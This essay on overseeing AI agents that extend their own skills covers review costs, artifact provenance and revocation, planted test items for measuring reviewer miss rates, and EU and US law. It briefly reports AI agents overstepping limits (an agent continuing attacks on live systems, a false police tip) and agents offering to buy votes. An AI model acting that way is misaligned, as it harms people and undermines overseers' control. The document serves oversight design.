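A person's attention is worth most where a mistake can't be put right later. Suppose a two-minute review costs €1.33, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Each review then prevents an average of 0.000136 dangerous actions. It pays for itself only if preventing one saves at least

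€1.33 / 0.000136 ≈ €9,800

A reviewer who caught half would lower this to about €2,700. A mistaken calendar change would rarely cost that much, because the company can change it back. Publishing a customer database could easily cost more. By this reasoning, the company should let most reversible actions run without review and spend the time it saves on carefully reviewing the rest.

A person or a program has to decide which actions are irreversible, and either can be wrong. If 80 of the wholesaler's 10,000 daily actions are irreversible and a program identifies 90% of them, the other eight go ahead each day without any human review. If the program also mislabels 2% of the reversible actions as irreversible, the reviewer gets 198 of those on top of the 72 identified correctly. At two minutes each, these 270 reviews would take nine hours, compared with under three hours if the program made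 no mistakes.

Letting the agent classify its own actions would be especially risky. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. An agent that believed those instructions would have concluded that its actions could have no outside effect, and a second model with the same instructions would probably have agreed. Learning the truth might not have stopped the agent either, since Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it realised it had reached live systems, according to Sophos.

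Sophos advises operators to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have proved that it can't. A harness could similarly treat every action as irreversible unless it has evidence otherwise, such as a saved copy of the file or a confirmed private destination. It would then be less likely to mislabel an irreversible action as reversible, but it would send more harmless actions to the reviewer.

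It would still miss the 1,200 product codes, because each change came with a saved copy of the old value. For those, the company could limit how many changes accumulate before someone inspects a sample, and schedule the inspection before staff use the codes to set prices.

The harness could delay some irreversible actions so that a person has time to cancel them, for example by holding outgoing email for an hour or payments until the evening. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the action goes through. An hour would be long enough to catch a payment with an extra zero, but not the false tip, which the police didn't hear of until 81 days after it was sent.

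## Controlling what enters and stays in the environment

Holding an email for an hour may stop one bad message. But if the agent wrote it by following a faulty skill, it will write another next week. To prevent that, a company has to control which artifacts its agents can use. Seven requirements recur in some form in the 2026 surveys of such systems. The harness can do much of the routine work, but the costs grow in different ways:

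| Requirement | Who would run it | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| A complete inventory | The harness | Number of artifacts |
| Provenance for every artifact | The harness | Number of changes |
| Approval of an exact version | A person or checker approves, and the harness compares versions | Number of versions that need approval |
| A test before admission | A test program, with requirements that a person wrote | Number and variety of new artifacts |
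| Renewed approval after material change | The harness detects the change, and a person or checker decides | Number of artifacts times number of model and tool changes |
| Expiry | The harness, with renewals by the employee responsible | Number of artifacts divided by their permitted lifetime |
| Revocation | The harness finds the descendants, and a person decides what to restore | Number of descendants |

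### Knowing what exists and where it came from

A company can't check or remove an artifact it doesn't know about. Employees can't keep an inventory by hand, because agents save so much without being asked. In an audit that Ding and colleagues cite, Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 entries in real assistants' memories and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

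The harness can instead add an entry whenever the agent saves something. A skill's entry would list its version, the employee responsible for it, the permissions it uses, and the files and services it depends on. Scheduled tasks, helper agents and access tokens need entries too. A separate program should regularly compare the inventory with what actually exists, because an agent with a shell can create files without the harness recording them, and some tokens exist only on a supplier's website.

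Provenance records are needed to show whether the agent wrote a skill after a successful task or copied it from a stranger's web page, because an inventory shows that the skill exists but not where it came from. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, notes that ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, but not which run or test justified accepting the edit. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller record: the earlier version, the proposed change, the evidence that prompted it, the test results, who authorised it, when it went live, and which version to restore if it fails. The agent must not be able to edit these records.

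The harness also has to preserve the source of anything the agent rewrites. If the agent summarises a hostile web page and saves only the summary, later sessions may treat the contents as the agent's own knowledge. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source was worse than an empty memory, because nothing was left to correct the conclusion with.

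At two kilobytes a record, storing 1,000 changes a day would take up only two megabytes. No employee could read them all, so the records are mainly useful for programs to search when something goes wrong.

### Approving an exact version

A skill can become harmful after a company approves it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists updates that change an extension's behaviour among the main supply-chain risks for agents. The usual remedy is to approve a fingerprint of the exact contents, as L3M does for Makefiles. Ding and colleagues describe a similar method for tools, in which a stored permission lapses when someone redefines the tool.

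A fingerprint takes a fraction of a second to compute, but it covers only the file. A skill that tells the agent to fetch the latest instructions from a web page keeps the same fingerprint when the page changes. The approval therefore has to cover everything the skill loads, or the harness has to block loading from outside.

### Testing before admission

An admission test keeps a new artifact in quarantine until the artifact passes. Li reports that in tests of a system called CoEvoSkills, removing the checker that screened new skills lowered the share of tasks completed from 71.1% to 41.1%.

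Chen and colleagues warn, however, that an update's success on a task shows it is useful but doesn't justify letting an agent reuse it more widely. For example, a skill that pays every invoice without checking it would complete every invoice task on time. The test therefore needs separate safety requirements.

Automated scanners can do part of this, but they miss some problems and raise false alarms. Li cites one that found 82.5% of vulnerable skills and was right in 86.7% of its alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues started with 2,887 alarms about possibly malicious skills. After they checked the code repositories the skills came from, only 0.52%, or about 15, still looked suspicious. At two minutes each, reviewing the original alarms would have taken a person 96 hours.

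Admitting only useful skills can improve safety indirectly by keeping the library small. Han and colleagues tested 49 public software-engineering skills and found that 39 brought no improvement and three made results worse. A company that required a measurable benefit would have admitted only seven, leaving 42 fewer to track, retest and perhaps revoke.

Some systems accept a change provisionally. PSN, which Li describes, reverses a change if the success rate on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. This catches frequent failures, but a skill that does harm once in 20 uses would have an 86% chance of getting through three tasks without doing any.

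### Changes that need a new approval

Reviewers can't approve every edit to a skill, but if no edit needed a new approval, an approved skill could become something they never reviewed. The company therefore has to define which changes require a new approval, preferably in terms a program can detect: a new permission, a new destination for data, a new script, or a broader description that makes the agent retrieve the skill for more tasks.

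The harness should compare each version with the last approved version, not just the previous one. Suppose the invoice skill contains a list of trusted suppliers whose bills need no check, and the agent adds one supplier at a time. No single edit looks important, but after 30 edits the company may be checking hardly any bills.

An artifact can also need a new approval even when its contents haven't changed, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. The wholesaler switched models twice in a year. At two minutes per skill, reviewing 400 skills would take 13 hours per switch, and reviewing 4,000 would take 133 hours. This is the hardest of the seven requirements to meet with human reviewers alone. The company could instead save each skill's admission tests, rerun them on the new model, and have people review only the skills whose results changed.

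### Letting artifacts expire

As old artifacts accumulate, an agent gets worse at finding the right one. Li reports a controlled experiment in which an agent chose the correct skill 96–98% of the time from a plain list of 16 to 32 skills, 78% of the time from 128, and 64% from 256. Better indexing delays this decline, but no one has shown that indexing prevents it.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of upkeep with AutoRefine, a system that periodically merges and deletes skills. When they switched off merging and deletion in a travel-planning test, the skill library grew to 4.5 times the size, the utilisation rate fell from 0.71 to 0.08, and the share of plans that passed fell from 35.6% to 31.1%.

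If skills expire when unused, the harness can lose ones needed for rare work, such as the annual stock count, so it should archive expired skills and test them again before restoring them. Giving each approval a fixed end date would also trigger a review of harmful skills that stay in use. If approvals lasted 180 days, the wholesaler would have to renew about two a day with 400 skills, or 22 a day with 4,000.

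Permissions also need end dates. Ding and colleagues describe a protocol by Deochake and colleagues in which a helper's authority expires within a set time after its parent agent stops running. Under such a rule, the supplier helper couldn't keep using its access for months after the company shut down the agent that created it.

### Removing a bad skill and its descendants

Suppose one supplier's delivery notes have a column for goods on back order. In February the wholesaler's agent reads that column as goods delivered, so the invoice skill it saves makes the company pay for goods that haven't arrived. Over the next few months the agent reuses the skill in several ways:

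| Label | Artifact | Made from | Contains the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Invoice skill, version 1 (February) | A session's results | Yes |
| B | Credit-note skill (April) | Copied from A | Yes |
| C | Invoice skill, version 2 (May) | Revised from A | Yes |
| D | Freight-charge skill (May) | A different session's results | No |
| E | Supplier-bill skill (July) | Merged from C and D | Yes |
| F | Memory that the supplier always delivers in full (August) | Results of using E | Yes |
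| G | Delivery-date skill (September) | Copied from B, without the matching step | No |

In October a warehouse worker notices the early payments. Deleting A achieves nothing, because the agent stopped using it in May. A search for A's exact wording may find B but will probably miss C and E, which the agent has reworded. It will also miss F, which shares no text with A.

If the harness recorded what each artifact came from, a program can follow the links from A to B and C, from B to G, from C to E, and from E to F. It suspends A and all five descendants, along with the Monday task that calls E. D stays in use because nothing in it came from A. The company then tests the suspended artifacts. G passes and goes back into use. The agent can rebuild E from D and a corrected version of C, but F must be removed because the deliveries it was based on were never complete.

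This takes more than version history. The record of a merge must list both parents. If the record for E listed only D, the program would miss E and F, and the early payments would continue. To connect F to E, the harness has to log which artifacts each session loaded before it saved anything. To find the early payments, it has to link each payment to the version of the skill in use at the time. If the company gave a copy to another firm, it also needs a record of that.

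Merging also widens the search for a bad artifact's descendants. Suppose the fiftieth artifact in a library is bad, and the agent bases each later one on a single earlier artifact picked at random. By the time there are 400 artifacts, the bad one has about seven descendants on average. If the agent bases each new artifact on two earlier ones, the average is about 50. At 800 artifacts, the first average roughly doubles and the second more than triples. Most of these descendants may be harmless, like G, but someone or something has to test them.

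Ding and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and colleagues that follows the same order. It first withdraws everything derived from the bad item, then restores only what passes validation and rests on valid sources. The method needs complete records of what each item was derived from, and merging 50 notes into a summary without listing them destroys those records. In tests by Jung and colleagues, current memory systems carried a change through to the entries that depended on it only 3% of the time.

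Keeping records of descent can also conflict with deleting personal data. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence, but a company can't erase a customer's data from it on request. The company could keep the links permanently and store the contents separately, where it can delete them, although the links may still reveal something about the customer.

Even complete revocation may not last, because the misleading delivery notes are still in the mailbox and the agent may learn the same wrong lesson from them again. Chen and colleagues recommend letting the agent resume learning after a repair and checking whether the fault comes back, but they found little research that does so. The wholesaler could add a back-ordered delivery to its admission test, which would catch a relearned skill even if the agent wrote it from scratch.

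### What the 2026 surveys agree on

Three of the surveys set out what governance of such a system needs, each with a different emphasis:

| Requirement | Li | Ding and colleagues | *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A manifest of each skill's dependencies and permissions | A structured record for each stored item | An explicit list of permissions outside the agent's control |
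| Provenance | A log of every addition, revision, merge, split and removal | Sources that survive summarising | A record of evidence, tests and authoriser for each material change |
| Exact version | Links between versions | Signed, versioned tool definitions | Behavioural contracts with version numbers |
| Admission test | Scanning, sandboxing and a release gate | Quarantine, then validation | Isolated tests, then gradual release |
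| Renewed approval | Checks that can run again as conditions change | Current authority for every action | Recertification after material change |
| Expiry | Removal of stale skills | Lapsing permissions | Expiry dates on memories |
| Revocation | Takedown and rollback | Deletion that reaches derived copies | Rollback of memory and policy as well as code |

All three papers call for provenance records, a test before admission and a way to reverse changes. Li treats skills as a software supply chain, and alone includes rules for marketplaces, such as what happens to abandoned code repositories. Ding and colleagues concentrate on whether a stored item still has authority to influence an action. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* gives the clearest procedure, with seven steps from proposing a change to keeping or reversing it. It also says that an agent may propose wider permissions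 but should generally not be able to grant them to itself.

The surveys draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys would be. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* also describes itself as a research draft that still needs a proper database search, so its list contains sensible proposals rather than findings.

Parts of the list are already in use. Hermes archives idle skills, and several commercial assistants let users view and delete memories. But according to Ding and colleagues, the public controls rarely show what a product derived from a memory or which actions it influenced. Revocation through copies, revisions and merges is still only a proposal. The missing pieces Li identifies include detailed records of such changes and estimates of what they would cost in a real deployment with 100 to 1,000 edits a day.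 Ding and colleagues found no work that proves a deleted item is gone from every summary, index and later action.

### A vote on new tools in Emergence World

A company could also let its agents decide together what to admit. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town where agents can do this. They ran five versions for 15 days with ten agents in each. Four versions each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

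An agent that wants a new tool submits a proposal, which needs 70% of the votes to pass. Once it passes, an administrator, itself an AI agent, asks for the code if the proposal doesn't include it. A separate code-review agent then looks for bugs and security flaws. The administrator makes a final check and adds the tool to the registry, where all the agents can use it.

Across the five towns, agents registered two tools, using one six times and the other three times. They may have had little need for more because the town already had over 120 tools, or the procedure may have discouraged them.

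The votes showed little scrutiny. In the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98% of the 332 votes agents cast on 58 proposals of all kinds were in favour. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85% as rubber-stamping. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, although the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all the towns.

The order of the steps matters more than the percentages because agents can vote before anyone has written the code. The vote therefore measures whether they want a tool, not whether a particular version is safe. The code reviewer has to judge safety, but nobody planted faulty tools to measure how often the reviewer misses them. The administrator's listed powers include registering tools but not removing them.

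One incident in the experiment is a good reason to check an inventory against what actually exists. In the mixed town, the administrator marked a proposal for a new agent as implemented, and residents published a letter of welcome, but the agent never appeared.

The study has only two tools and one reported run for each town, so it can't show whether collective admission works. It does show that a high voting threshold doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Also, ten agents running on the same model are not ten independent voters.

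### Rules written for a fixed product

Product regulation usually assumes that the product on sale is the one the regulator or manufacturer assessed. Two sets of rules allow for AI systems that change after that assessment, but only if the maker describes the changes in advance.

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

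Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act doesn't say how this applies when the customer's agent makes the change by saving a skill.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check which dates are in force. Under Article 111, the duties apply to most high-risk systems already on the market when they begin only if the system's design later changes significantly. If an agent adds 20 artifacts a day, it would be hard to tell which one made the change significant.

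In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
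- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain an image-reading program on new scans and release the new version only if it meets stated accuracy targets. The guidance recommends that the modifications be specific enough to verify and validate, and that they keep the device within its intended use.

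The rules for medical devices and for high-risk systems under the EU Act are the closest legal models for approving a system that will change, though neither set applies to the wholesaler's invoice agent as used here. Both would fit a plan such as "update the invoice skill monthly and release it if it passes these 500 test invoices". They fit "save whatever procedures turn out to be useful" much less well, because nobody can describe those changes or their effect on performance beforehand.

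### Certifying limits instead of contents

An assessor could instead certify the limits within which the agent may change. The wholesaler's certificate might state that the agent can refund at most €50 per order and €1,000 a day, that it can send data only to listed suppliers, and that no skill enters the library without passing the admission test. The agent could then add 20 artifacts a day without invalidating the certificate. A higher refund limit or a new destination for data would require a new assessment.

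This could work for authority, because the harness can enforce such limits whatever the artifacts contain. Systems such as L3M suggest that an assessor could have formal proofs that some of these limits hold. The assessor would examine the harness, the limits and the admission process, so the work would not grow with the number of skills.

Limiting an agent's authority works less well for performance. The EU Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and an agent's accuracy depends on the skills it follows. Such limits would not reveal that the agent was misreading delivery notes. A faulty refund skill could stay within a limit of €1,000 a day and still lose the company €365,000 in a year.

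The certificate would therefore also need performance limits, which the harness would check by testing the current library every night. If the agent matched fewer than, say, 98% of the test invoices correctly, the harness would restore the last library that passed. This is close to an FDA change control plan, except that it specifies the results the agent must keep achieving instead of the changes it may make. The tests would cover only the kinds of work someone had thought to include, so if the agent began handling customs declarations, the certificate shouldn't extend to them until the company had added tests for them.

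## Testing the gates and assigning responsibility for them

Testing the invoice library every night measures the agent's work. The company also has to test the gates, because a gate that flags no problems may be missing them.

Suppose the refund gate blocks nothing in March. Either no bad refunds arrived, or nine a day arrived and the clerk approved them all. The log shows only approvals in both cases, and customers rarely report overpayments. A gate that blocked 20 refunds is just as hard to judge, because the total number of bad refunds could have been 21 or 200.

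### Planting dangerous items

To calculate a miss rate, someone has to know how many dangerous items reached the gate. The easiest way is to put them there. An evaluator writes refund requests that the clerk ought to reject, mixes them into the ordinary queue and counts how many the clerk approves:

estimated miss rate = planted items approved / planted items

The harness must stop a planted refund even after the clerk approves it. The list of planted items must be stored where neither the clerk nor the agent can read it. If the agent learns from past work, the harness must also keep planted items out of its memory. Otherwise the agent might treat an approved fake refund as a precedent and save a skill based on it.

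A few items are enough to expose a bad gate. If the clerk approves 17 of 20, the true miss rate is between 62% and 97%, with 95% confidence. Showing that a gate is good takes many more. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance that the gate catches all *n* planted items is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 / n

If a gate catches all of 300 planted items, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but a gate that missed more than 1% would probably have missed at least one of the 300. Every miss in the test raises the number of items needed:

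| Upper bound to be shown | No items missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The evaluator should fix the number of items in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result.

A classifier can judge 3,000 items in an afternoon. A clerk who reviews about 109 cases a day might get two planted cases among them, so testing the clerk on 300 planted cases would take 150 working days, or about seven months. If the agent adds 20 artifacts each working day, it will have added 3,000 by the end of the test, and the result will reflect how the gate performed on different work from what it then handles.

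The calculation also assumes that the items are unrelated. Suppose the evaluator writes 30 requests and makes ten variants of each. If the outcomes within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective votes among AI judges applies here too:

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The 300 items then provide only as much information as about 55 unrelated ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If the gate catches everything, the evaluator can't estimate this correlation from the test results, so they have to vary the items from the start.

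### When real dangers differ from the test

A planted item represents a danger that somebody thought of. Suppose 80% of the bad refunds that reach the wholesaler resemble the planted ones, and the gate misses 1% of those but half of all the others. The real miss rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

The test would still show 1%. Similarly, the repaired gates in *Bounded Loops* passed one test and then let through a new kind of damage.

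How often planted items appear also matters. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An evaluator who plants many items to finish sooner may therefore make the clerk more alert than usual and measure a miss rate that is too low.

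One remedy is to take some test items from real incidents and near misses, and have people who have never seen the gate write others. Another is to thoroughly investigate a sample of actions the gate has already approved, which can reveal dangers nobody imagined but is slow. On the earlier assumptions, about 1.1 of the wholesaler's 10,000 daily actions are dangerous and get through, so an investigator picking at random would need about 9,000 two-minute reviews, or 300 hours, to find one. It makes more sense to sample mainly from large payments, new recipients and recently added skills, with a small random sample from everything else.

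### Load limits and separate roles

Planted items can also show how many cases a reviewer can handle. An evaluator would need about 100 planted items early in sessions and another 100 late in them to reliably detect a drop as large as the one among Anthropic's testers (from about 17% to 5%). The company can then set the caseload limit at the point where detection starts to fall.

A limit based on attention can require more staff than one based on time. The clerk's 109 cases take 3.6 hours, about half a working day. But if detection falls after 50 cases a day, the company needs three clerks, who would spend the rest of their time on other work. When all three reach their limit, the harness should hold further requests until the next day, because otherwise requests would go through without review when the agent is busiest.

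Different people should build, operate and evaluate the gate. The programmer who wrote it knows what it checks and will tend to write test items that it catches. The clerk who runs it benefits from a good score. At the wholesaler, the IT department could build the gate, the refund team could operate it, and an evaluator who reports to the owner could plant the test items. A company with five employees can't staff all three roles, but it could exchange evaluators with another small firm.

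An outside auditor would check the evaluator by planting some items of its own, comparing the inventory with what exists, and confirming that the load limits held in the busiest week as well as on average.

The company also needs a rule that every incident, including those that someone caught by luck, is reported to the evaluator with the version of each skill involved. The evaluator can turn each incident into new test items and warn any other firm that uses the same skill.

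### A budget for new artifacts

An agent that adds artifacts faster than people or programs can check them leaves the company with two choices. It can check less carefully or admit fewer artifacts. A growth budget commits it to the second by capping new artifacts at its measured review capacity:

new artifacts allowed per week = reviews per week − planted items − renewals due

Suppose the wholesaler has ten hours a week for reviewing artifacts, at ten minutes each. That allows 60 reviews, two of them of planted items. If approvals last 180 days, a library of 400 skills needs about 16 renewals a week. That leaves enough reviews to admit 42 new artifacts. The agent produces 100 in a five-day week, so 58 have to wait in quarantine or be dropped.

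The allowance shrinks as the library grows:

| Skills in the library | Renewals a week | New artifacts allowed a week |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 42 |
| 800 | 31 | 27 |
| 1,200 | 47 | 11 |
| 1,490 | 58 | 0 |

With fixed capacity, the library can therefore grow to about 1,490 skills. After that, the company can admit a new one only by retiring an old one or adding capacity.

The company has to measure review capacity because a reviewer can always go faster. At six minutes each, the same ten hours allow 100 reviews, including 82 of new artifacts. Suppose the share of planted unsafe artifacts that the reviewer catches then falls from 90% to 60%. If 1% of new artifacts are unsafe, the company admits about 0.33 unsafe ones each week instead of 0.04. It admits twice as many artifacts as before and nearly eight times as many unsafe ones. Under the budget, it would count only reviews done at a speed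 that keeps detection above a stated target.

When the budget runs out, the agent can keep matching invoices with its existing skills, but the harness stops it from adding skills, scheduled tasks or helpers to the shared environment. Automated admission tests can raise the limit. If they could settle four in five cases, 42 human reviews would cover 210 new artifacts. But the company would first have to check the tests by planting unsafe skills among those they screen, and repeat the check whenever the agent takes up a new kind of work.

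An agent could also get around the limit by packing ten procedures into one large skill. Counting minutes of review instead of artifacts would prevent most of this.

### What the law requires

Four laws come closest to these requirements, but none sets a maximum miss rate or requires planted items. The EU AI Act covers certain uses of AI. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

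| Law | Main requirement for oversight | Does it reach a deployed environment that extends itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | Only the developer's own internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Only the developer's own internal use |
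| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as New York's, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Only the developer's own internal use |

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

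Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the legal effect of this mention of automation bias as a duty on providers to enable awareness. A training video can easily provide awareness, but a clerk who has watched one may still approve 17 bad refunds out of 20. A court could read "effectively" as requiring evidence of performance, but the article doesn't define the word. A speaker in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

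Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. But both see the same suggestion from the system, so they may make the same mistake.

The wholesaler's invoice agent is not high-risk, but an agent that ranked the wholesaler's job applicants would be. Even for that agent, Article 14 fits a growing environment poorly. It allows oversight measures that the provider builds in and measures that the customer carries out, but the provider has to identify both kinds before the system goes on the market. A gate for skills that the agent saves a year after that works under this scheme only if the provider planned for it.

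The article doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the postponement the Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

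The three American laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they manage such risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law can therefore apply to an AI company whose own agents build up skills and tools, but only for catastrophic risk.

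Its customers are not "frontier developers", because the law counts computing used to train a model or later modify it, and a customer's agent can save 4,000 skills without using any. The reporting threshold is also high. The false murder tip that Claude submitted in July would almost certainly not have counted as a critical safety incident, since it injured nobody and did no damage large enough to qualify.

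The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A large developer that fails to report, or that breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

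Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to experts in model safety and to unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

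This audit checks compliance rather than testing the gates. If a framework promises only that a person reviews certain actions, an auditor could confirm that the reviews happen. The law doesn't require the auditor to find out how many dangerous actions the reviewer approves.

### Company rules and voluntary guidance

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). GeekWire journalist Todd Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft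 Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

The last of these rules would help any customer with a gate, because an agent that accepts a refusal doesn't look for a way around it. But the rule governs the model's behavior, not what customers let accumulate around the model. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training, and it would also have to test whether its models follow the code.

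Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) aims its guidance at companies that deploy agents. Version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. It also recommends controls on small changes that could have large effects, which would suit an agent that edits its own skills. The framework is voluntary, but of all these documents it comes closest to what the wholesaler needs.

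The latest version suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, both of which are easy to record. Response times can reveal a clerk who approves refunds in two seconds, but an override rate of 3% could mean that the clerk caught every bad refund or only one in ten. The company could find out which by planting bad refunds among the requests and counting how many the clerk catches.

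The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before agents of this kind were common. The framework calls on organisations to define, assess and document their human oversight, and to evaluate whether their ways of measuring risk work. In August 2025, NIST proposed security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The wholesaler could build a testing programme on the framework, but would have to set its own acceptable miss rates and load limits.

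### Who answers for a missed danger

Suppose a clerk approves a €4,000 refund for goods that the customer never returned. It was the clerk's 130th case that day, and the screen didn't show the delivery record. The clerk is still the obvious person to blame, because the log contains their name. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

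Planted items offer a fairer test. If other clerks with the same screen and workload miss most planted refunds of this kind, replacing the clerk won't help. The manager who set the workload is responsible for it, and whoever designed the screen is responsible for the missing record. The clerk is responsible if the evidence was on the screen, the workload was within the limit, and the clerk had the authority to refuse. If a skill is kept in use after a warning, the employee listed in the inventory as responsible for that skill is accountable.

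Responsibility between companies is less settled. The RAISE Act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else caused the harm. The developer might blame a customer that had switched off its permission checks, and the customer might reply that the model ignored its instructions. Contracts can settle some of this beforehand, but both sides would need logs of which checks were on.

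Writing 300 varied test items at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, so a company with ten kinds of gated work would need 750 hours. A small firm can start by writing 59 items for its most dangerous kind of action, which takes about 15 hours and can show a miss rate below 5%. Firms that use the same harness could share items, though developers might then train their models on them. If even 15 hours is too much, the firm can keep the agent's authority so narrow that a missed danger would do little harm.

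Auditors have a conflict of interest that the Illinois rules reduce but don't remove. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may not be hired again. Having a regulator assign auditors, or forcing companies to change them every few years, would weaken that dependence. A regulator could measure the auditor's miss rate too, by planting known defects in the material and checking whether the auditor reports them.

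Pressure to loosen the gates is harder to deal with because wrongly blocking an action is more visible than wrongly allowing one. People notice a wrongly blocked refund the same afternoon, but a refund that should have been blocked may surface months later or never. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks can add to this pressure by encouraging them to promise less, although all three states require large developers to publish and justify any material change to them within 30 days.

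A company could require anyone who wants a looser gate to first rerun the planted items on the new version and show both error rates to the evaluator. Exceptions could expire after a month unless someone renews them. An owner can still overrule the evaluator, but should have to sign for the decision so that the clerk doesn't take the blame for what the looser gate lets through.
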